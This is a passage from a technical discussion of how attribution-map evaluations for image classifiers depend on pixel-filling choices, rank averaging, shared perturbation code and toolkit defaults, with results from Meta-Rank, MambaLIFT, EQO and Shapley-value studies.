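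Even when the figures are correct, someone has to decide which settings to average. Two of the three accepted fillings are noise, so noise counts twice as much as blur. This matters on MNIST, where saliency led with uniform noise and LRP led with blur. Adding a third type of noise would shift the weight further toward noise, even if no one picked a setting to make a particular method win. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier.

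The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, as the paper notes. Suppose method A beats B in two settings and loses in a third. If these are the only two methods, A has the better average rank. Now add a method C that comes last in the first two settings and between B and A in the third. A's ranks become 0, 0 and 2, and B's become 1, 1 and 0, so the two tie even though their own results haven't changed.

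### Combining 26 test cases

Meta-Rank, the 2024 benchmark by Duan and colleagues, averages over networks, datasets and removal orders. Its datasets contain satellite photographs, food, scenes and ImageNet objects. It tests 13 combinations of network and dataset with both removal orders, which gives 26 test cases.

1. Rank eight attribution methods in each test case by how removing pixels affects the network's accuracy.
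2. For each pair of methods, calculate P, the share of cases in which the first beats the second.
3. Convert this share into log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Winning 20 of 26 cases gives ln(20/6), or about 1.2, and winning half of them gives 0.
4. Give each method a score κ such that the difference between two methods' scores matches their log odds. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so eight scores can usually match the log odds only approximately.

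Before combining the cases, Duan and colleagues measured how well their rankings agreed. They called agreement strong if the rank correlation was above 0.8.

| What differs between the two cases | Pairs with strong agreement |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

By contrast, the rankings hardly changed between later stages of the same network's training. An evaluator therefore learns little from testing more checkpoints of one network, but may get a different ranking with another architecture.

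Gradient times input leads the combined ranking with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07. DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an image and a reference back through the network, is third with 1.08. The other five methods have negative scores, from −0.05 for saliency to −3.97 for deconvolution, an early backpropagation method. The gap between the first two corresponds to gradient times input beating integrated gradients in about 56% of cases, or 14 or 15 of 26, which is close to chance.

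Duan and colleagues describe positive scores as good performance and negative scores as inferior. But the eight scores add up to zero, so some would be negative even if all the methods were excellent. The comparison doesn't include a random order, which would have shown which methods do better than chance.

Meta-Rank's main weakness is that it does not vary the replacement strategy. Duan and colleagues expect the bias from removing pixels to be "more neutralized" as the test cases become more diverse. Averaging over diverse cases reduces errors that differ between them, but not an error they all share. The three leading methods all score a pixel by its contribution relative to a reference, which for gradient times input is zero. In the linear model, a zero reference helps when the test also replaces removed pixels with zero. If Meta-Rank does the same, as tests of this kind often do, its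 ranking may partly reflect that match.

Duan and colleagues' own check supports this concern. They repeated four cases, filling the removed pixels with ROAD's noisy average of neighbouring pixels. For gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the three leaders of Meta-Rank, accuracy fell faster when the pixels ranked least important were removed first than when the most important were. By this test, the three methods ranked pixels roughly the wrong way round.

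Duan and colleagues say this result "contradicts the facts" and give it as one reason for not using ROAD, along with ROAD's running time and remaining inconsistencies. We would also expect this result if the three methods suited one filling and not another. Rejecting a filling because respected methods fail with it unintentionally favors those methods, even if the other reasons for rejecting it are sound.

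### Averaging scores over three fillings

Another approach is to average the scores themselves. *Learn to Rank*, which introduces the attribution method AHA, averages each measure over black, mean-colour and blurred fillings, and also reports the results for each filling. One of its measures is positive perturbation, the accuracy-based version of deletion, for which lower is better. The table compares AHA with TIS, a method that removes sets of tokens from a vision transformer.

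| Filling | TIS | AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.1474 | 0.1489 |
| Mean colour | 0.1619 | 0.1647 |
| Blur | 0.2098 | 0.2005 |
| Average | 0.1731 | 0.1714 |

TIS wins with two of the three fillings, but AHA has the better average score because its lead with blur is larger than its two deficits combined. Averaging ranks would put TIS first, so the choice between averaging scores and ranks can also decide the winner. This choice matters less for the refined version of AHA, which adjusts each map to the image in three extra steps and beats TIS with all three fillings.

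Changing the whole test protocol can also reverse the ranking of two methods. MDA optimises its map for the evaluation measures, one image at a time. On the averaged test with 50,000 images, TIS leads MDA by 0.496 to 0.456 on insertion score minus deletion score. Under MDA's own protocol, which uses 5,000 images with high-confidence predictions, a black filling for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion, MDA leads by 0.624 to 0.565.

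Combining black and blur does not explain this reversal, because TIS still leads by 0.568 to 0.523 when we take the deletion scores for black and the insertion scores for ordinary blur from the larger test. The choice of images or the adapted blur must account for the rest. Varying only the type of filling would not have revealed this.

### When two settings answer different questions

Averaging over settings is useful when they are interchangeable, like several random draws of the same noise, but it can mislead when they measure different things. In the MNIST example, saliency beats LRP by 4.96 with noise, and LRP beats saliency by 3.65 with blur. Averaged over both fillings, saliency scores 21.60 and LRP 22.25, so the two methods look nearly equal even though they differ by much more with each filling.

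The fillings may disagree because they test different things. Blur mostly removes ink, so it tests whether the map highlights the strokes the network needed. Noise adds marks to blank paper too, so it also tests whether the map highlights the places that had to stay blank, such as the gaps that distinguish a "3" from an "8". A developer should use the blur result to learn whether the network can handle faint handwriting and the noise result to learn whether it can handle dirt on the scanner, because the average of the two doesn't show either.

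Removing the most important parts first tests whether the prediction needs them, while removing the least important first tests whether the remaining parts are enough. In the photograph of two goldfish, either fish alone is enough for the prediction, so neither one is needed. A combined score can't show which property a map captures, so a paper that reports one also has to give the separate results.

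### Fixing the filling in advance

*MambaLIFT* chose one main test beforehand and then checked its result with another filling. It split 2,000 ImageNet images in half and used the first half to tune both the new method and its closest rival, MambaLRP, a version of LRP for the same family of networks. It used the second half only for the final comparison, with the mean colour as the filling.

Both methods score about 4 on SRG calculated from logits. The paper also reports a repeat of the test with blur, using the same maps. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP on a smaller and a larger network.

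| Filling | VMamba-T (smaller) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Blur | 0.00 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

The new method is better on both networks when the filling is the mean colour, but meets only weaker criteria when the filling is blur. With blur, it is "non-inferior" on the smaller network, meaning that the interval excludes a deficit of 0.10 or more, and "equivalent" on the larger one, meaning that a 90% interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The paper's abstract states that the advantage depends on the filling. Averaging over both fillings would have shown a modest lead and hidden this dependence.

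The larger differences remained after the change. MambaLIFT also beat integrated gradients with the same noise references on both networks and with both fillings, and the intervals for this lead run from 0.95 to 1.70. The comparison with integrated gradients is therefore more reliable than the one with MambaLRP.

Testing on fresh images prevents the tuning from exploiting chance features of the first half, but the tuning can still fit the method to the mean-colour filling, because both halves used it. The tuning also covered more settings for MambaLIFT (15 combinations of a propagation parameter and a reference) than for MambaLRP (five parameter values). The blur test is a useful check for this fitting because nobody retuned the maps for it.

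The tuning also shows that the linear model does not reliably predict the best reference for a deep network. Under the linear model, integrated gradients should do best when its reference matches the filling, but in the mean-colour test on the smaller network it scored only 0.42 with a mean-colour reference, compared with 2.54 with the noise references.

Fixing the filling in advance limits the author's freedom but doesn't make the chosen filling right. Readers also have to trust that the choice came first, unless the author published the plan before running the test. The second analysis changed only the filling. Both tests rank pixels separately and remove 10% of the image per step, so neither shows whether MambaLIFT would still lead in a test that removes whole patches.

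## One shared perturbation module for all methods

Fixing the settings in advance helps only if they apply to every method in the comparison. Often they don't, because researchers take maps and tests from different libraries, each with its own conventions. A shared perturbation module, one piece of code that removes patches for every method, prevents many of these accidental differences, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen filling is a good one.

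### Accidental differences

The word "zero" can be confusing because the colour it refers to depends on how the images are scaled. For networks trained on ImageNet, the usual normalisation takes a red value between 0 and 1, subtracts the dataset's average of 0.485 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.229. Black becomes about −2.12, and a normalised value of 0 is the average red. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) instead rescales images to between −1 and 1 before scoring explanations, which makes 0 a medium grey.

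| Scale of the model input | Value of black | Colour at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | black |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | medium grey |
| ImageNet normalisation | −2.12 red, −2.04 green, −1.80 blue | average colour of the dataset |

A researcher who builds maps with a zero reference and tests them with a zero fill may therefore be using two different colours. In the linear model, this kind of mismatch was enough to change which method scored best.

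"Black" and "mean colour" are ambiguous too. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) lists zeros and black as separate references, and defines black as the smallest value in the current image. In a foggy photograph whose darkest value after normalisation is −0.5, this "black" is a medium grey. On the breast scans, filling with the scan's own lowest intensity separated the maps from a random order far better than a fixed black of −10 did. In one study, Pihlgren and Främling built their maps with the average colour of the dataset but tested them with the average colour of each image. For a photograph of a snowfield, the dataset average is a medium grey and the image average is nearly white.

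The map and the test may also use different outputs. Suppose a network with two classes gives a photograph a class score of 5 for "goldfish" and 3 for "eel", so the probability of "goldfish" is 88%. Replacing one patch lowers the scores to 4 and 1. The class score for "goldfish" has fallen, but its probability has risen to 95%. A map computed from the class score marks this patch as evidence for "goldfish", which worsens the map's result on a test that records the probability. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) uses the class score to build its own maps and the probability to test them.

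Maps also differ in resolution. On a ResNet50, Grad-CAM usually produces a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell covers four patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The software has to enlarge this grid, and the method it uses can change the order in which patches are removed. For example, a single row of five cells might have scores of 0, 4, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. If the software copies each cell's score to all its pixels, the two patches under the 4 are removed first. If it uses bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores, those two patches average only 3, while three of the four patches under the last two cells still average 3.5 and are removed first.

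The number of steps affects the score even when the order stays the same. Method A in the first section's example had outputs of 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.35. Removing two patches at a time leaves only 0.90, 0.20 and 0.05, which average 0.38. Finally, some researchers explain the predicted class and others the correct one. These differ for a misclassified photograph, and a map for one is a poor guide to the other.

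### What the module does

The module takes five inputs and returns an altered image:

x′ = perturb(x, patches, grid, replacement, seed).

Here x is the model input, after resizing, cropping and normalisation. The second input lists the patches to remove, and the grid gives their size, shape and offset. The replacement is a rule with all its parameters, such as "blur with a 15-pixel kernel", and the seed fixes any random numbers. For most replacements, the module can compute

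x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·r,

where r is an image that consists wholly of filling, and m is 1 for pixels that stay and 0 for pixels in the listed patches.

The module should create r once for each photograph and copy patches from it. If it drew new noise at every call, two methods that removed the same patches would get different images, and their scores could differ by chance. Inpainting needs another solution because the content of a hole depends on what surrounds it. The module can derive the random numbers from the photograph and the set of missing patches, so that the order of removal has no effect. Attention masking has no r, so a module for it would return the unaltered image with a list of tokens to hide.

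Three checks catch many errors. An empty list must return the original image, a complete list must return the same image for every method, and shuffling the list must not change the output.

To see how two methods use the module, take Grad-CAM and occlusion on one photograph, with 196 patches.

1. The evaluator prepares the model input and runs the network. The predicted class becomes the target for both methods.
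2. Grad-CAM computes its 7 by 7 map. A fixed rule enlarges it, and the evaluator averages it within each patch.
3. Occlusion calls the module 196 times, with a different single patch each time, and records how far the probability falls.
4. The evaluator sorts both lists of 196 scores with the same rule for ties.
5. For each method, the evaluator passes the first 14 patches to the module, then the first 28, and so on up to 196, and averages the network's outputs.

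Both curves start with the intact image and end with the same fully replaced one, so only the 13 images in between can differ between the methods. Occlusion needs the module to build its map, but Grad-CAM does not.

A score is hard to interpret without its settings, so the evaluator should store the two together. A complete record for Grad-CAM could look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
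| Network and preprocessing | ResNet50 with named weights, shorter side resized to 256 pixels, central 224 by 224 pixels, ImageNet normalisation |
| Images | list of file names |
| Class and output | class predicted for the intact image, probability |
| Map | last convolutional layer, bilinear enlargement, negative values set to zero |
| Filling used to build the map | none |
| Patch grid | squares of 16 pixels from the top left corner, average score per patch, random ties |
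| Replacement | 0 in all channels of the model input |
| Steps | most important first, 14 patches per step, plain average of 15 outputs |
| Seed | 7 |
| Random order | its score under the same settings |

Parts of this design already exist in xaitk-saliency, a Python toolkit whose *Implementations* documentation page describes image perturbation as a separate component. One such component, for a variant of RISE, accepts a seed and can export its configuration as a dictionary. The seed is empty by default, so a user who wants repeatable masks has to set it.

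### One evaluator for every map

The simplest way to share a module is to use it only for scoring. Each method produces its map in its own way, and one evaluator tests all the maps. Zhang and McMillan recalculated every value in their comparison tables this way, using the same images, resolution, target class, removal steps and filling for all methods within each condition. They did this because insertion and deletion scores change with each of these choices, so numbers copied from other papers would not be comparable. They present their own values as comparisons within a table.

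A shared protocol can require changes to a method. FG-VCE, for example, explains why a network confused two similar classes. Zhang and McMillan tested its output as a single map for the predicted class. This keeps the comparison uniform, but it scores FG-VCE on a task it was not designed for.

The same paper shows that a map can score well under a shared evaluator without being faithful. Zhang and McMillan's method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches directly for the masks that give the highest insertion curve. They then tested whether the network still relied on the features behind its original prediction. For each image, they switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowered the class's probability most, until the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with these channels off. The results below are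 for a ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score left with channels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without constraints | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |

EQO has the best insertion score by a wide margin, but it keeps most of that score without the channels that supported the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, meaning that the altered images lead to the right class through other internal features. The same search made the ResNet50 predict the requested class in 97.1% of trials even when starting from a black image. EQO also had the worst deletion score in the comparison, a warning sign that an evaluator who reported only insertion would have missed.

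Even with a shared evaluator, the methods still differ in how they make their maps. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network, from the final convolutional layer to the output, while integrated gradients usually explains the whole network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argued that explaining only the last part is much easier, and compared methods at the same layers. They treated the earlier layers as preprocessing, applied each method to the rest, and enlarged every map to image size with bilinear interpolation.

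One test joined four photographs of different classes into a square and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the photograph of the class being explained. An evenly spread map gets 25%. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did little better than that when applied to the input pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final convolutional layer. Much of their apparent gap with Grad-CAM therefore came from the choice of layer.

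Resolution seems to be part of the reason. When Rao and colleagues heavily blurred the input-level maps from integrated gradients, the maps outperformed Grad-CAM on VGG11, even though they still explained the whole network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found similar trends across layers in seven networks, including much deeper ones.

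These experiments measure localisation, so we don't know how much a deletion ranking would change. Averaging scores within patches already smooths a noisy map, which may narrow the gap. But if methods are compared only at the final layer, integrated gradients no longer explains which pixels led to the features there. An evaluator can report each method both at its usual layer and at a common one.

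For methods that hide parts of the image, Pihlgren and Främling also question studies that compare the original implementations without correcting for differences in segmentation and sampling.

### Building maps with the evaluator's module

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values also remove patches to build their maps, so they can use the same filling as the evaluator. Blücher and colleagues measured how much this helps. They added Shapley values to the SRG comparison in which LRP had come first among the methods that score individual pixels. The comparison used only 25 patches, but these allow more than 33 million combinations of visible and hidden patches, so they estimated the Shapley values from a sample.

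| Method | Filling used to build the map | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | simple inpainting, as in the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | none | 0.35 |
| PredDiff | simple inpainting, as in the test | 0.33 |
| ArchAttribute | simple inpainting, as in the test | 0.25 |

PredDiff removes one patch at a time from the intact image, and ArchAttribute restores one patch at a time to a fully replaced image. For Shapley values, the choice of filling made a difference of up to 0.07, and the mean colour was the worst of the four fillings that Blücher and colleagues tried. Matching the filling helped, but it did not determine the order of the methods here, since Shapley values beat LRP even with the mean colour, and PredDiff lost to LRP despite its matching filling.

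Blücher and colleagues also tried every pairing of the four fillings. The next table shows how much the SRG of the Shapley values dropped when the two fillings didn't match.

| Filling in the test | Built with mean colour | Built with training image | Built with histogram colour | Built with simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training image | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
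| Histogram colour | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

Using the same filling to build and test the maps was best in three of the four rows, and in the fourth the training-image filling beat it by a negligible 0.0015. The effect of a mismatch varied widely. Maps built with pixels from a training image did almost as well as matched maps when the test used the mean colour, but maps built with the mean colour did 0.065 worse than matched maps when the test used a training image. If the test's filling were unknown, the training image would have been the safest choice for building these maps.

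The claim that matching does not decide the order has limits. In another comparison, Blücher and colleagues filled the removed patches with a diffusion model, which was too slow for computing Shapley values, so no Shapley values could be built with the same filling as the test. They removed the most important patches first and measured the improvement over a random order. Shapley values scored 0.22 when built with training images and 0.20 when built with the mean colour, while LRP scored 0.21. The filling used to build the map therefore decided whether Shapley values beat LRP, though the margins were only 0.01.

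Even the mismatched Shapley values use the same 25 patches as the test. LRP scores individual pixels, and the evaluator then averages those scores within each patch. Part of the 0.05 lead over LRP may come from this shared grid, but the experiment can't show how much because it varied only the filling. The match was still incomplete, because the Shapley values explain the logarithm of the probability, while the test records the probability itself. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 count equally in the Shapley map, but in the test the first is 90 times as large.

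### Is matching an unfair advantage?

A deletion test measures how a network's output changes when a particular filling replaces particular patches. A map built with the same filling predicts this change directly, so a high score is correct in that sense. If a biologist wants to know how a seal detector's output changes when ice replaces a seal, a map built with ice is more useful than one built with black squares.

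The advantage is easiest to see with occlusion. Suppose the test removes one patch per step, using the same filling, patches and output as occlusion. Occlusion has already measured the drop from removing each patch alone and ranks the largest first, so no other method can produce a larger drop at the first step. This isn't guaranteed at later steps, because the patches interact. That may be why PredDiff, which works the same way, fell behind LRP over 25 steps. Shapley values measure each patch's effect with many combinations of the other patches missing, which is closer to what happens over the whole test.

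The score is misleading as evidence of faithfulness in general, because a method that can adopt the test's filling benefits from information that LRP and saliency cannot use. It is better to test maps built with both matching and different fillings, and publish all the scores, than to ban matched fillings. Under a ban, some methods would still match by accident and others would score lower because of an unlucky mismatch. If a method leads only when the fillings match, the claim should cover only that case.

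Zhang and McMillan tested whether a result depended on the filling by building maps with EQO and with VM, a constrained version that keeps the network's activations close to those for the intact image. They built and tested each map with the same filling. On 500 photographs with VGG16, unconstrained EQO scored higher than VM on insertion, by 0.194 with zero filling and by 0.260 with blur. Both methods scored much higher with blur, so only the gap between them within each filling is informative. EQO led with both fillings but relied on rerouting, so matching the fillings did not fix the underlying problem.

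### What existing toolkits decide for the user

Quantus, a Python library for evaluating explanations, offers a pixel-flipping test that accepts either finished maps or a function that computes them. By default, the test replaces features with "black", changes one feature per step and records probabilities. A map with one score per pixel on a 224 by 224 image therefore takes 50,176 steps. Users can set the number of features per step, but there is no setting for a patch grid, so they have to add one to remove whole patches. The user also chooses the layer of the map, the enlargement and the crop.

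Quantus has a shared set of perturbation functions, including replacement with a fixed value, blur with a 15-pixel kernel, noise, and the noisy average of neighbouring pixels used in ROAD. Some of their defaults suit other tests better than removal. For example, the Gaussian noise function adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the existing pixels, which on ImageNet-normalised images typically changes a pixel by less than one brightness level out of 256. A removal test that used this default would remove practically nothing, and every map would look equally poor.

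The value Quantus uses for "black" also needs checking. According to its documentation, Quantus calculates "black", "white" and "mean" from the image array it receives, so these colours may vary with the photograph and with any normalisation the user applied first. The function also accepts a numerical value, which avoids this ambiguity.

Captum, a library for computing attribution maps, instead uses a default reference of zero, which is the mean colour for a normalised image. Users commonly combine the two libraries, and a Quantus tutorial for ImageNet installs both. With the default settings, Captum would build maps with the mean colour and Quantus would test them with black, although the user chose neither. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* sets black explicitly in one of its faithfulness tests, so the choice is visible in the code.

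Neither default is wrong, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that even the original paper on integrated gradients suggested several references for images. But a default makes it easy to overlook the choice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* handles this better. Besides rescaling the images, it turns off Quantus's default treatment of colour channels, in one test replaces square patches instead of random single pixels, and lists these changes.

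### A poor choice that everyone shares

Sharing a module makes the cause of a difference easier to find, but the result still depends on the settings. Picard and colleagues used a single toolkit, Xplique, with default settings for every attribution method, and the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods still changed with the filling. The rest of the code stayed the same, so the filling must have caused the change. But the methods that need a filling kept their own default throughout, so changing the test's filling also changed which methods matched it. Separating these effects would require repeating the experiment with attribution maps rebuilt for each filling.

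A shared filling can also put all methods at the same disadvantage. On the breast scans, every map was tested with the same black patches, and even the best barely beat a random order, so the comparison was almost uninformative. A less extreme shared filling may still favour some methods over others, as zero favours gradient times input in a linear model. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* notes that any way of perturbing images biases the evaluation, and treats its scores as valid only for its own protocol.

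Errors in the code are harder to notice when everyone uses the same module, because their results will agree even when the module is wrong. If two laboratories write their own tests and one misplaces the crop, their scores will probably disagree and someone may look for the reason. Running a second implementation on a few images takes little work and helps catch such errors.

A shared module makes it easier to test other settings, because the evaluator can change the replacement strategy or the patch grid for all methods at once. Each ranking still applies only to the settings that produced it, and averaging the rankings has the problems described in the previous section.
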